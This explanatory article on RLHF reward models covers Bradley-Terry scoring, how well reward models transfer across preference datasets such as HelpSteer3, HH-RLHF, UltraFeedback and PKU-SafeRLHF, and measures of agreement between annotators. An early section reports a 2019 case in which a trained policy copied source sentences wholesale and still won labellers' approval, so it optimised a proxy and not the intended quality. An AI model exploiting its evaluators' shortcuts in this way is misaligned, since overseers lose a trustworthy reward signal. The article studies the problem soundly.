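# Testing whether reward models carry over to new datasets, and whether human preference data is reliable

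## Preference data, reward models and the two questions asked of them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. For language models, people usually compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns from those choices to score any response. Further training then makes the language model, called the policy at this stage, more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

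Learning from comparisons predates chatbots, and Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace its modern form to two independent papers from 2011. They also note that keeping the reward model separate from the policy lets researchers evaluate it on its own. This raises the questions of whether a reward model trained on one collection of human choices still predicts the choices in another, and whether those choices are reliable enough to serve as a test.

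Human comparisons are now one source of feedback among several. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers can train on the result of that check. Elsewhere they often use another AI model's judgement, which costs less than a cent, compared with a dollar or more for a human's, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; November 2026 edition). Developers still use human data where no program can check the answer, such as when judging the pace or plot of a story, an example from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Lambert writes that leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage, although the mix of human and AI labels behind their latest models is unknown.

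### A preference pair

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes a Reddit post by a 20-year-old man who wants advice about his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach with a girl he met at a festival. Two language models summarised the post. Summary A mentions a beach date with a girl he met a few days ago and includes his questions about what to bring and do. Summary B mentions that this is his first ever date, that they will cycle there, and that he feels nervous and excited and would like tips.

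Suppose a labeller compares two responses to a post, A and B, and picks B. The post is the prompt, B is the chosen response and A is the rejected one. Together they make one preference pair. A preference dataset is a collection of such pairs that share a set of prompts, response sources, annotators and instructions.

The label shows only that the labeller preferred B to A. Lambert stresses that the chosen response need not be correct, and that a model can still learn from the comparison when both responses are right or both are wrong. The label also doesn't record the reason for the choice. The labeller may have valued the detail about the first date, or may just have liked the longer summary.

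### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that the probability of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is written as e raised to a score r, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

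The last expression is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose A 69% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction. A single score therefore has no meaning by itself, and raw scores from two reward models are not comparable.

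The reward model is usually a language model with one small extra layer, which converts its internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number. Training adjusts it to minimise a loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the labeller chose A and 1.17 if the labeller chose B. The more surprising label, B, also changes the scores more during training. If 70% of a large group choose A, the average loss on that pair is lowest when the model predicts A with 70% probability, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.85. A well-fitted reward model thus gives contested pairs smaller score differences than clear ones. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested this on Anthropic's data. For reward models trained only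 on helpfulness comparisons, the predicted probabilities matched the observed choices very well. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident.

Most published tests use a cruder measure called pairwise accuracy, which is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. If that happens in 720 pairs out of 1,000, accuracy is 72%, and guessing would give 50%. Only the order of the two scores matters, so a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 5.

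### How label checks entered the method

Early experience showed that a reward model can fit its labels and still fail to capture what its designers wanted. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Freelancers working through the company Scale AI picked the best of four texts. Their written instructions for summaries called for accuracy and usefulness and warned against information absent from the source, but did not mention copying.

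The trained policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time when summarising news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to the human-written references in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. They concluded that the labellers had evaluated something other than the quality the researchers had in mind.

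Two of the researchers also labelled a sample of 100 queries. With four options, random choices would match 25% of the time. A researcher and a hired labeller picked the same text 44% of the time on a task about cheerful writing and 38% of the time on Reddit summaries. (The paper's main text gives these figures as 38% and 46%, which its appendix lists as the agreement between two labellers.) The two researchers agreed with each other 62% and 61% of the time on the same tasks. Part of the disagreement therefore came from the difficulty of the task, since even people who had designed it together differed on about four items in ten. The rest suggests that the researchers and the labellers applied different standards.

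In OpenAI's next summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix this. They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, sent regular feedback, and monitored agreement between labellers and researchers throughout. They also collected comparisons in large batches, because continuous collection in the earlier project had let poor labels into training before anyone detected them.

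### The datasets that recur

Seven preference datasets appear repeatedly in research on transfer and label reliability:

- OpenAI's summary comparisons, from the project by Stiennon and colleagues, contain 64,832 choices between summaries of Reddit posts.
- HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, has a helpful part of about 118,000 comparisons and a harmless part of about 44,000, by the counts that Bai and colleagues give.
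- UltraFeedback (2023) takes its labels from GPT-4, not from people, as Wang and colleagues explain in their review of earlier datasets.
- HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), from NVIDIA, contains 40,476 human-labelled comparisons on general, scientific, coding and multilingual tasks.
- PKU-SafeRLHF, by Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, contains 166,800 comparisons. Some carry separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, others a single label that trades the two off.
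- Community Alignment, by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.
- PRISM, which Zhang and colleagues use as their main point of comparison, contains 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people, with an emphasis on conversations about values.

The datasets' prompts come from different sources. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own messages, asking for help in one part of the dataset and trying to provoke harmful answers in the other. HelpSteer3-Preference draws on real conversations between users and chatbots. In PKU-SafeRLHF, language models generated more than three quarters of the prompts from examples for each category and severity of harm.

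The responses also come from different models. Anthropic mostly used its own models of 52 billion parameters, whereas each HelpSteer3 comparison uses responses from two of 17 openly licensed models. The opening responses in PRISM come from 21 models. Using more models does not guarantee a wider choice, however. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses at random from a model, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no response that expressed traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. An annotator who would have preferred such a response cannot show it. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues therefore had one model write several deliberately different responses together, and added one ordinary response as a fourth option.

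Bai and colleagues selected crowdworkers by the quality of their writing and did not filter them by agreement. HelpSteer3-Preference required annotators to have a relevant degree for scientific tasks and work experience for coding tasks. It used more than 6,400 annotators, with three to five labelling each comparison. PKU-SafeRLHF combined a team of about 28 annotators with AI labelling.

Instructions to annotators range from loose to specific. Anthropic largely let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. For the harmlessness data, workers picked the more harmful response, so their pick is treated as the rejected response when training for harmlessness. HelpSteer3 annotators had to penalise answers in the wrong language and consider whether code had enough comments. Developers also treat close calls differently. Anthropic dropped comparisons with the weakest level of preference.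 NVIDIA kept the three labels per comparison that agreed best, removed comparisons where even those three were far apart, and left ties out of reward model training. Removing close calls usually makes a dataset easier to predict, so 75% accuracy on one dataset is not necessarily better than 70% on another.

### Why a held-out split cannot show transfer

Developers commonly test a reward model by measuring its accuracy on a held-out split, a random portion of the pairs set aside before training. Bai and colleagues' standard split reserved 5%. A good result shows that the model has learned a pattern and not merely memorised its training pairs.

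Transfer is how well a model trained on one dataset, the source, predicts the labels of another, the target. A held-out split does not measure this, because it has the same prompts, response sources, annotators and instructions as the training data, and so shares anything peculiar to the dataset. In HH-RLHF, for example, roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80% of the data when Anthropic reviewed its workers. A random split of that data therefore tests whether a model can predict the choices of largely the same 20 people it was trained on.

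A reward model that rates responses only by word count can look respectable on held-out data. If annotators in the source dataset choose the longer response in 65% of pairs, the model's accuracy on the held-out split will be about 65%. The fault shows up only when the model is tested on a target dataset where length doesn't predict preference in the same way. Its accuracy will be 45%, for example, where annotators choose the longer response only 45% of the time.

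Whether a reward model carries over to new data matters even to a developer who only plans to use their own dataset. During training, the policy begins to produce text unlike the text that annotators compared, so a reward model in use is always applied, to some degree, outside its own dataset. Ziegler and colleagues warned of this shift in 2019 and collected new labels throughout training to counter it.

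### Three readings of a low score

Suppose a reward model scores 74% on a new dataset, well below its score on its original dataset. At least three situations would produce that result.

The model may be poor. The target labels are sound, and the model is wrong about 26% of them.

The labels may be noisy. If the model identifies the truly better response in 90% of pairs, but 20% of the labels have been flipped at random, the model again agrees with 74% of the labels. It matches the label when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) and when both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02).

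Alternatively, the two groups of annotators may have different standards. In this scenario, the model reproduces the source annotators' standard perfectly and the target annotators are careful and consistent, but the two groups would make opposite choices on 26% of the pairs.

More or better training may help a poor model, but it will do little about noisy test labels, which need relabelling. Where standards differ, somebody has to decide whose standard the policy should follow, because greater accuracy won't settle that.

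The last two readings are both plausible. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF assumes that annotators hold a preference and that the labelling task captures it. They cite decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion, which would add noise. They also observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Such annotators can each be consistent and still disagree, because they are judging different qualities.

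The score alone seldom separates the three cases, but accuracy well below 50% does rule out random noise, which only pulls accuracy towards 50%. Bai and colleagues found accuracy that low when they tested reward models trained mainly on helpfulness data on harmlessness data, and vice versa. Their workers had rewarded different qualities in the two parts of the data, but the two standards could be reconciled, since a model trained on both parts learned to predict both.

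Most cases require further evidence. Training a reward model on the target dataset itself shows how predictable its labels are. Collecting several labels for the same pair, or asking one person the same question twice, measures the noise in the labels. If disagreement correlates with who the annotators are or what instructions they had, that suggests a difference in standards.

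## Testing a reward model on datasets it was not trained on

To measure transfer, researchers train a reward model on each of several preference datasets and then test every model on all of them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose two or more datasets that share a broad aim, such as helpfulness.
2. Set aside test pairs from each dataset, and remove prompts that also occur in another dataset's training pairs.
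3. Train one reward model per dataset, with the same base language model, the same training settings and, ideally, the same number of pairs.
4. Test every model on every set of test pairs, including the set from its own dataset.
5. Enter the pairwise accuracies in a table, with a row for each source dataset and a column for each target dataset.

Figures in the same column come from the same test pairs, so they can be compared directly. Figures in the same row come from different datasets, and some datasets have labels that are easier to predict than others. The transfer gap adjusts for this by taking the accuracy of a model trained on the target dataset and subtracting the accuracy of a model trained on the source dataset, both measured on the target. Suppose a source-trained model scores 70% on one target and 62% on another, where the target-trained models score 80% and 66%. The gaps are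 10 points and 4 points, so the model carried over better to the second dataset, even though it scored lower there.

A new dataset may differ from the training dataset in four ways. New prompts test whether the model can judge answers on unfamiliar subjects. New response sources test whether it can judge text from language models with different tendencies, such as longer answers or more frequent refusals. New annotators test whether it has learned more than the preferences of one group. New annotation instructions change what the annotators are asked to judge.

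*HAF-RM* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier version of the design. It sorted five datasets into a chat group and a safety group, trained each model on one dataset, and tested it on the others in the same group. A conventional reward model based on Mistral-7B-Instruct averaged 73.2% when tested on the dataset it was trained on and 68.0% on the others. The paper reports only each model's average across the datasets it was tested on, which hides the differences between individual datasets.

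### Three helpfulness datasets

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) published full tables for three helpfulness and three harmlessness datasets in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They used two base models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They mainly studied reward models that learn from another model's labels, but for reference they also trained models on each dataset's original labels. They call these "strong ceiling" models.

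The Llama reference models gave these results for helpfulness, where Anthropic Helpful is the helpful part of HH-RLHF:

| Trained on | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Accuracy on Anthropic Helpful | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

In every column, the model trained on that dataset did best. Subtracting the other figures in the column from its score gives the transfer gaps. The table below lists them for both base models, in percentage points calculated before rounding:

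| From source to target | Gap, Llama | Gap, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful | 11.7 | 12.9 |
| Anthropic Helpful to HelpSteer3 | 11.6 | 13.9 |
| HelpSteer3 to UltraFeedback | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| UltraFeedback to HelpSteer3 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful to UltraFeedback | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| UltraFeedback to Anthropic Helpful | 8.0 | 8.3 |

For Llama, the gaps are nearly identical in both directions. Raw accuracy is higher when a model trained on Anthropic's data is tested on HelpSteer3 (67.8%) than in the reverse case (61.0%) because Anthropic Helpful is harder to predict, even for a model trained on it.

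Models trained on the other two datasets lose less performance when tested on UltraFeedback than the UltraFeedback model loses when tested on them. This holds for both base models. One possible reason is that UltraFeedback's labels come from a single judge, GPT-4, and so have fewer dataset-specific labeling patterns that a model trained on other data would miss. Le and colleagues did not test this explanation.

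The gaps are largest between HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful, which also differ most in the length of their chosen responses. These responses average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3, 275 in UltraFeedback and 56 in Anthropic Helpful.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) found the same asymmetry between UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, with the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF combined. The HH-RLHF model scored 10.0 points lower on UltraFeedback than the model trained on UltraFeedback, while the UltraFeedback model scored 14.1 points lower on HH-RLHF than the model trained on HH-RLHF. Raw scores are especially misleading on Skywork, a third dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs. The UltraFeedback model scored 82.6% on Skywork, higher than the 81.1% it scored on its own test pairs, but a model trained on Skywork scored 92.6% there,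 so the transfer gap was still 10.0 points.

### When a model from another dataset wins

The harmlessness results break the pattern. Besides Anthropic Harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF, Le and colleagues used RAIL, a smaller dataset that rates responses on several responsible-AI criteria. The Llama reference models scored as follows:

| Trained on | Accuracy on Anthropic Harmless | Accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF | Accuracy on RAIL |
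|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

The model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored lowest on PKU-SafeRLHF's own test pairs. It scored 3.4 points below the model trained on Anthropic Harmless and 7.2 points below the one trained on RAIL, so both transfer gaps are negative. The Qwen models ranked in the same order, with 95.3% for the one trained on RAIL, 93.2% for Anthropic Harmless and 88.1% for PKU-SafeRLHF.

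RAIL has 7,862 training pairs and PKU-SafeRLHF has 26,874, so having more training data cannot explain RAIL's lead. Le and colleagues also trained a Llama model with about one billion parameters on half of the RAIL pairs. It reached 93.6% on PKU-SafeRLHF, more than four points above the eight-billion-parameter model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself.

A target-trained model's score is therefore only a lower bound on how predictable the labels are. For PKU-SafeRLHF's test labels, the RAIL model raises that bound from 89.3% to 96.5%. The best score in each column, whichever model achieved it, is a safer reference. Using it raises the average harmlessness gap across both base models from 2.0 to 4.4 points. The helpfulness gaps stay the same because the target-trained model had the best score in every helpfulness column.

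Something about training on PKU-SafeRLHF seems to limit the model's accuracy. SEAM, one of Le and colleagues' comparison methods, discards the original labels on half of the training pairs. The large model writes reasons for and against the responses, and a small model uses them to choose new labels. A Llama model trained on these replacement labels reached 93.9% on PKU-SafeRLHF's test pairs, which kept their original labels. The original training labels may be noisier than the test labels, or the reference model may have overfitted to the training labels. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

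### Shared prompts and the case of RAIL

Transfer looks better than it is when two datasets share prompts. Suppose 20% of the target's test pairs use prompts from the source model's training data, with similar responses. If the model gets 90% of those pairs right and 65% of the others, it scores 70% overall, so the transfer gap appears five points smaller than it would on new prompts alone. Le and colleagues do not describe checking for prompts that appear in more than one dataset.

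RAIL may be a case of this. Le and colleagues cite *RAIL in the Wild* (Verma, Prasun and colleagues, 2025) as its origin, but that paper describes no preference pairs. It takes Anthropic's record of the values that its chatbot Claude expressed in 308,210 conversations and sorts those values under eight headings, such as fairness and privacy.

The company behind that paper, Responsible AI Labs, also publishes a dataset called RAIL-HH-10K. The name resembles that of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and the size is consistent with the roughly 9,700 RAIL pairs that Le and colleagues used after removing ties. RAIL's prompts average 137 tokens, close to the 149 in Anthropic Harmless and well above the 61 in PKU-SafeRLHF. Its chosen responses are also closer in length to Anthropic's than to PKU-SafeRLHF's. This evidence suggests that RAIL reuses Anthropic's prompts, but it is circumstantial.

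Reused prompts would help explain why the gaps between RAIL and Anthropic Harmless are small (for Llama, 0.8 points in one direction and 2.3 in the other). They would not by themselves explain why both models do so well on PKU-SafeRLHF, unless that dataset also shares prompts with RAIL and Anthropic Harmless.

Developers can guard against overlap between training and test data. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI filtered out prompts that shared a long opening passage and assigned each customer's prompts entirely to either the training data or the test data. A study that tests a reward model on a new dataset needs a similar filter for prompts that overlap with the training dataset.

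### Accuracy below 50%

Le and colleagues did not test helpfulness models on harmlessness data, but Meta came close to doing so in 2023. While building the chat model Llama 2, it compared its own reward models with public ones on six test sets. One of the public models, SteamSHP-XL, had been trained to predict which answers forum users find helpful. It scored 75.7% on forum data from Stanford's SHP dataset, 54.7% on OpenAI's summary comparisons, and 34.2% on Anthropic Harmless.

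SteamSHP-XL scored 34.2% on Anthropic Harmless, so reversing every choice it made would have given 65.8%. Its scores evidently tracked something that mattered to Anthropic's workers, but in the wrong direction. Reversed labels in the test set are an unlikely explanation, because three other reward models in Meta's comparison scored between 68% and 75% on the same pairs.

The better explanation is that the datasets judge responses by opposed standards, which also explained the results of Anthropic's own tests between its helpfulness and harmlessness data. A response that complies with a dangerous request looks helpful, and one that refuses looks harmless. SteamSHP-XL also scored below half (43.8%) on comparisons that Meta collected for safety.

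Meta's own reward models did better on most of the public test sets, but this is weak evidence of transfer. Meta had mixed public preference data into the models' training, so several of those test sets were no longer new to them.

### How much of the loss comes from the change of dataset

Le and colleagues mainly studied weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Researchers use this setup to study how people might supervise future AI systems more capable than themselves. Le and colleagues split each dataset's training pairs in half. A small model, the teacher, learned from the original labels on one half and then labelled the other half. A larger model, the student, learned only from the teacher's labels.

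A student tested on a new dataset has two handicaps: it learned from a different dataset, and its labels came from a weaker model. To separate them, Le and colleagues compare three models on the target's test pairs. Model T learned from the target's original labels, model S from the source's original labels, and model W from the weak labels on the source. The total shortfall then splits into two parts:

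accuracy of T − accuracy of W = (accuracy of T − accuracy of S) + (accuracy of S − accuracy of W)

The transfer gap is T − S, and the loss from weak labels is S − W. With HelpSteer3 as the source, Anthropic Helpful as the target and Llama as the base model, T scored 72.64%, S scored 60.98% and W scored 54.42%. W therefore scored 18.22 points below T, with 11.66 points due to the change of dataset and 6.56 due to weak labels.

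Across all 24 combinations of source, target and base model, the change of dataset cost 5.22 points on average. The additional cost of weak labels depended on the training method:

| Method | Change of dataset | Weak labels | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on weak labels | 5.22 | 1.15 | 6.37 |
| Extra reward for confident predictions | 5.22 | 1.05 | 6.27 |
| SEAM | 5.22 | 2.83 | 8.05 |
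| ANCHOR, Le and colleagues' own method | 5.22 | 0.23 | 5.45 |

Even SEAM lost more points from the change of dataset than from the weak labels. The average gap of 5.22 points combines 8.4 points for helpfulness with only 2.0 for harmlessness, and the harmlessness figure includes the four negative gaps on PKU-SafeRLHF. The overall average would be about 6.4 points if measured against the best reference model in each column.

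The second part of the split is less certain. Le and colleagues do not say whether models T and S learned from all of the training pairs or only half. If they learned from all of them, the apparent harm from weak labels is partly due to the student having less data.

### Keeping the model close to its starting point

A pretrained language model turns text into internal representations, long lists of numbers that already contain much of the information needed to judge responses. ANCHOR (Representation Anchoring) is based on the hypothesis that reward models may fail to transfer because training on a single preference dataset pulls these representations towards features specific to that dataset.

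Le and colleagues therefore keep a frozen copy of the pretrained model during training. Both models read each response, and the method measures how far the student's final-layer representations have moved from the frozen copy's. A penalty for that distance goes into the loss:

loss = preference loss + λ × mean squared distance from the frozen copy

Le and colleagues chose a weight λ of 0.0001 using HelpSteer3's validation data and kept it for every other dataset. They discard the frozen copy after training. In a representative run, the method added about 14% to the training time.

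For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, the penalty raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%, about level with the 61.0% of the model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels. For the Qwen student, accuracy on the same transfer fell from 59.4% to 56.8%, below its small teacher's 59.4%. On average across all combinations, ANCHOR reduced the shortfall by less than one point compared with plain training on weak labels.

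Le and colleagues also used the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 to test whether simpler restrictions would work as well as ANCHOR. Stopping training early and limiting how many parameters could change each helped, but less than ANCHOR on both targets. Penalising changes to the model's weights, instead of its representations, did better than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback and worse on Anthropic Helpful. A penalty one hundred times stronger lowered accuracy on all three datasets, so some movement from the starting point seems necessary.

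Another test was closer to how developers use reward models. Llama reward models had to pick the best of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. The plain student trained on HelpSteer3 succeeded 45.2% of the time, and the ANCHOR student 48.9%.

All of these results come from student models trained on weak labels. Le and colleagues did not apply ANCHOR to models trained on the original labels, so their results don't show whether it would narrow the ordinary transfer gap.

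### Training size

Transfer tables often compare training datasets of very different sizes. In Le and colleagues' data, Anthropic Helpful has 115,396 training pairs and HelpSteer3 has 17,708. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, doubling the training data raised accuracy by about 1.1 points. Using that rate as a rough guide, Anthropic Helpful's size advantage of 2.7 doublings would add about three points. That could explain much of a 4-point accuracy gap, but not a 12-point one.

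In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) kept the training sets the same size, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested every model on the same UltraFeedback test pairs, which another reward model had relabelled. The model trained on UltraFeedback scored 82.2%, against 78.4% for SHP, 74.8% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 74.0% for HH-RLHF. Even with equal amounts of training data, the models trained on other datasets scored about 4 to 8 points lower.

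Their experiment also bears on the hypothesis behind ANCHOR, because Pukdee and colleagues left the pretrained language model unchanged and trained only a simple scoring layer on its representations. The gaps appeared even though those representations could not drift, so drift cannot be the only cause of a transfer gap, though it may widen one.

Pukdee and colleagues propose another cause, which is that the source data may lack information needed to score responses in the target dataset. Suppose that no response in the source dataset refuses a request. Two scoring rules that differ only in whether they reward or penalise refusals would then fit the source equally well, so the source data could not be used to choose between them for a target full of refusals.

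They measure this risk with a quantity called connectivity. For any two scoring rules the model could learn, they divide the difference between the rules on the source's pairs by the difference on the target's responses. Connectivity is the lowest ratio over all pairs of rules. A low value means two rules can look almost the same on the source and still diverge on the target.

Connectivity to the UltraFeedback test set was 15.1 × 10⁻⁴ for SHP, 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ for HH-RLHF and 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ for PKU-SafeRLHF. SHP's higher connectivity is consistent with its smaller gap, but PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite its lower connectivity. UltraFeedback's own training data produced the best model with a connectivity of only 9.0 × 10⁻⁴. Pukdee and colleagues attribute that to the larger differences between the scores of its chosen and rejected responses. Four datasets are too few to show how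 well connectivity and score differences together predict transfer.

### Chance

Accuracy on a limited number of test pairs also varies by chance. For an accuracy p, written as a fraction, measured on n independent pairs, the standard error is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Le and colleagues' study uses 915 test pairs from HelpSteer3. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 915), or about 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±3 points. For Anthropic Helpful, which has 2,332 test pairs, the standard error at the same accuracy is about one point.

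The gaps of 8 and 12 points on HelpSteer3 are much too large to be due to chance. It is less clear which outside dataset is better to train on for HelpSteer3. The UltraFeedback model scored 71.3% and the Anthropic Helpful model 67.8%, but a different sample of 915 pairs might reverse that order. The Qwen models ranked in the same order, but this is only limited evidence that the order would hold, because they were tested on the same pairs.

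Le and colleagues trained each model three times from different random starting points and give the standard deviation of the results. These figures measure variation from training but not from the choice of test pairs. About 40% of the cells in the accuracy tables have a standard deviation of either 0.72 or 0.77, and no cell has one above 0.77. Real measurements would rarely repeat like this, so the figures are a poor guide to how much the results vary.

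### Changing one thing at a time

Le and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets differ in prompts, response styles, response sources and labelling rules all at once. Their results therefore show how much accuracy falls when the dataset changes, but not which difference causes the fall. Two older experiments at OpenAI changed fewer things at a time.

The 2020 summarisation project trained reward models on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on summaries of news articles. The texts and summaries were new, but the task was the same and the labels came from the same project. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with labellers on 62.4% of the news comparisons, and one with 6.7 billion parameters agreed on 66.5%. OpenAI trained no reward model on news comparisons, so we cannot calculate how much accuracy was lost by training on Reddit posts instead.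 Labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time, which suggests that the larger model lost little, although agreement between people is not the same as the highest accuracy a model can reach.

In 2022, the InstructGPT project changed only the annotators. OpenAI divided its labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups and tested it on the fifth. It repeated this until each group had served as the test group. Accuracy was 69.6% on the labellers left out of training and 72.4% on those whose choices the model had learned from. (An appendix to OpenAI's paper attaches these two figures to the opposite groups, apparently by mistake.)

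Switching to new annotators therefore lowered the score by 2.8 points, about a third of the average helpfulness gap in Le and colleagues' study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different base models and datasets. The 2.8-point drop probably understates the effect of hiring entirely new people, since all five groups had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions.

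## Agreement between annotators and how it is measured

The labellers who judged OpenAI's news summaries agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. Whether that is high or low depends on how often the labellers would have agreed by chance, whose judgements the researchers compared, and which comparisons they left out.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. If they choose the same response in 730 of 1,000 preference pairs, raw agreement is 73%. With more than two annotators, researchers usually average the agreement across all pairs of annotators who labelled the same item.

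Some of this agreement would occur even if nobody read the responses. Chance-corrected statistics remove it:

corrected agreement = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 1 when annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

For preference pairs, chance agreement is 50% if the two responses appear in random order and at least one annotator has no habit of favouring one side. Suppose one annotator picks the response on the left 50% of the time and the other picks it 70% of the time. By luck, both pick the left response in 35% of pairs (0.5 × 0.7) and the right one in 15% (0.5 × 0.3), which adds up to 50%. Raw agreement of 73% then becomes:

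(0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

If annotators always agreed on 46% of the pairs and tossed coins for the other 54%, they would agree on 73% overall, since half of the coin tosses would match. By the same calculation, the 66.9% agreement for news summaries is equivalent to always agreeing on only 34% of the pairs and tossing coins for the rest.

### Four statistics

The common statistics share this basic formula but estimate chance differently and suit different data:

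- **Cohen's kappa** suits two annotators who label the same items. It estimates chance from how often each of them uses each label. A weighted version suits ordered scales, because it counts a wide disagreement as worse than a narrow one.
- **Fleiss' kappa** suits items that all have the same number of labels, even if different people supplied them. It estimates chance from how often the whole group uses each label.
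- **Krippendorff's alpha** suits incomplete data, where some items have more labels than others. It also works with ordered scales and numerical scores.
- **Gwet's AC1** is meant for data in which one label is much more common than the rest. With two labels, it sets chance agreement at 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of one label.

For preference pairs in random order, p is about 0.5, so all four statistics are roughly 0.46 when annotators agree on 73% of pairs. The choice of statistic matters more for labels such as "unsafe" or "contains a factual error", which may apply to few responses.

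Researchers do not always follow these guidelines. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), the predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, about 1,000 annotators rated responses on ordered scales, and groups of them rarely rated the same set. The paper cites this as its reason for using weighted Cohen's kappa instead of Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, although alpha handles missing ratings well. The choice probably made little difference, because weighted kappa and alpha are usually close when the ratings come from a large pool of people.

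### When one label is rare

Suppose two annotators check 1,000 responses for safety. Each calls 50 of them unsafe, or 5%, but they have only five of those in common:

| | Second annotator: unsafe | Second annotator: safe |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: unsafe | 5 | 45 |
| First annotator: safe | 45 | 905 |

They agree on 910 responses, or 91%. For Cohen's kappa, chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. For AC1, it is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. The two results are far apart:

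kappa = (0.91 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.05

AC1 = (0.91 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.90

Kappa is low because the annotators barely agree on which responses are unsafe. When one flags a response, the other flags it only 10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance, so the labels are almost useless for finding unsafe responses. Kappa alone doesn't show that the annotators still agree on 91% of all responses. If the two labels were equally common, the same kappa of 0.05 would mean they agreed on only 53%.

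AC1 is high because the annotators agree on most of the safe responses, but this takes little skill. Two people who each flagged 5% of responses at random would agree on 90.5% of them and have an AC1 of about 0.895. Publishing the four counts, or the agreement for each label separately, is more informative. Here, agreement is 10% for "unsafe" and 95% for "safe".

Franzone, Noël and colleagues encountered this problem in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) when they had four AI judges label 1,139 answers to legal questions by how well the supplied documents supported them. The judges agreed 84.3% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.379. Franzone and colleagues point out that 86% of the answers received the label "fully supported", which raised the agreement expected by chance to 74.7%. AC1, calculated from the same figures, would be about 0.83.

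Uneven labels only partly explain the low kappa for support, which was also harder to judge than correctness. When the same judges assessed whether the answers were correct, chance agreement was again 74.7%, but they agreed 94.2% of the time and kappa was 0.771. They disagreed about support almost three times as often as about correctness.

### Agreement with whom

Papers use the word "agreement" for three comparisons. Comparing annotators with each other shows how much a label depends on who gave it. Comparing annotators with researchers shows whether the annotators apply the standard the researchers intended. Comparing each annotator with the majority shows how far individuals depart from the group.

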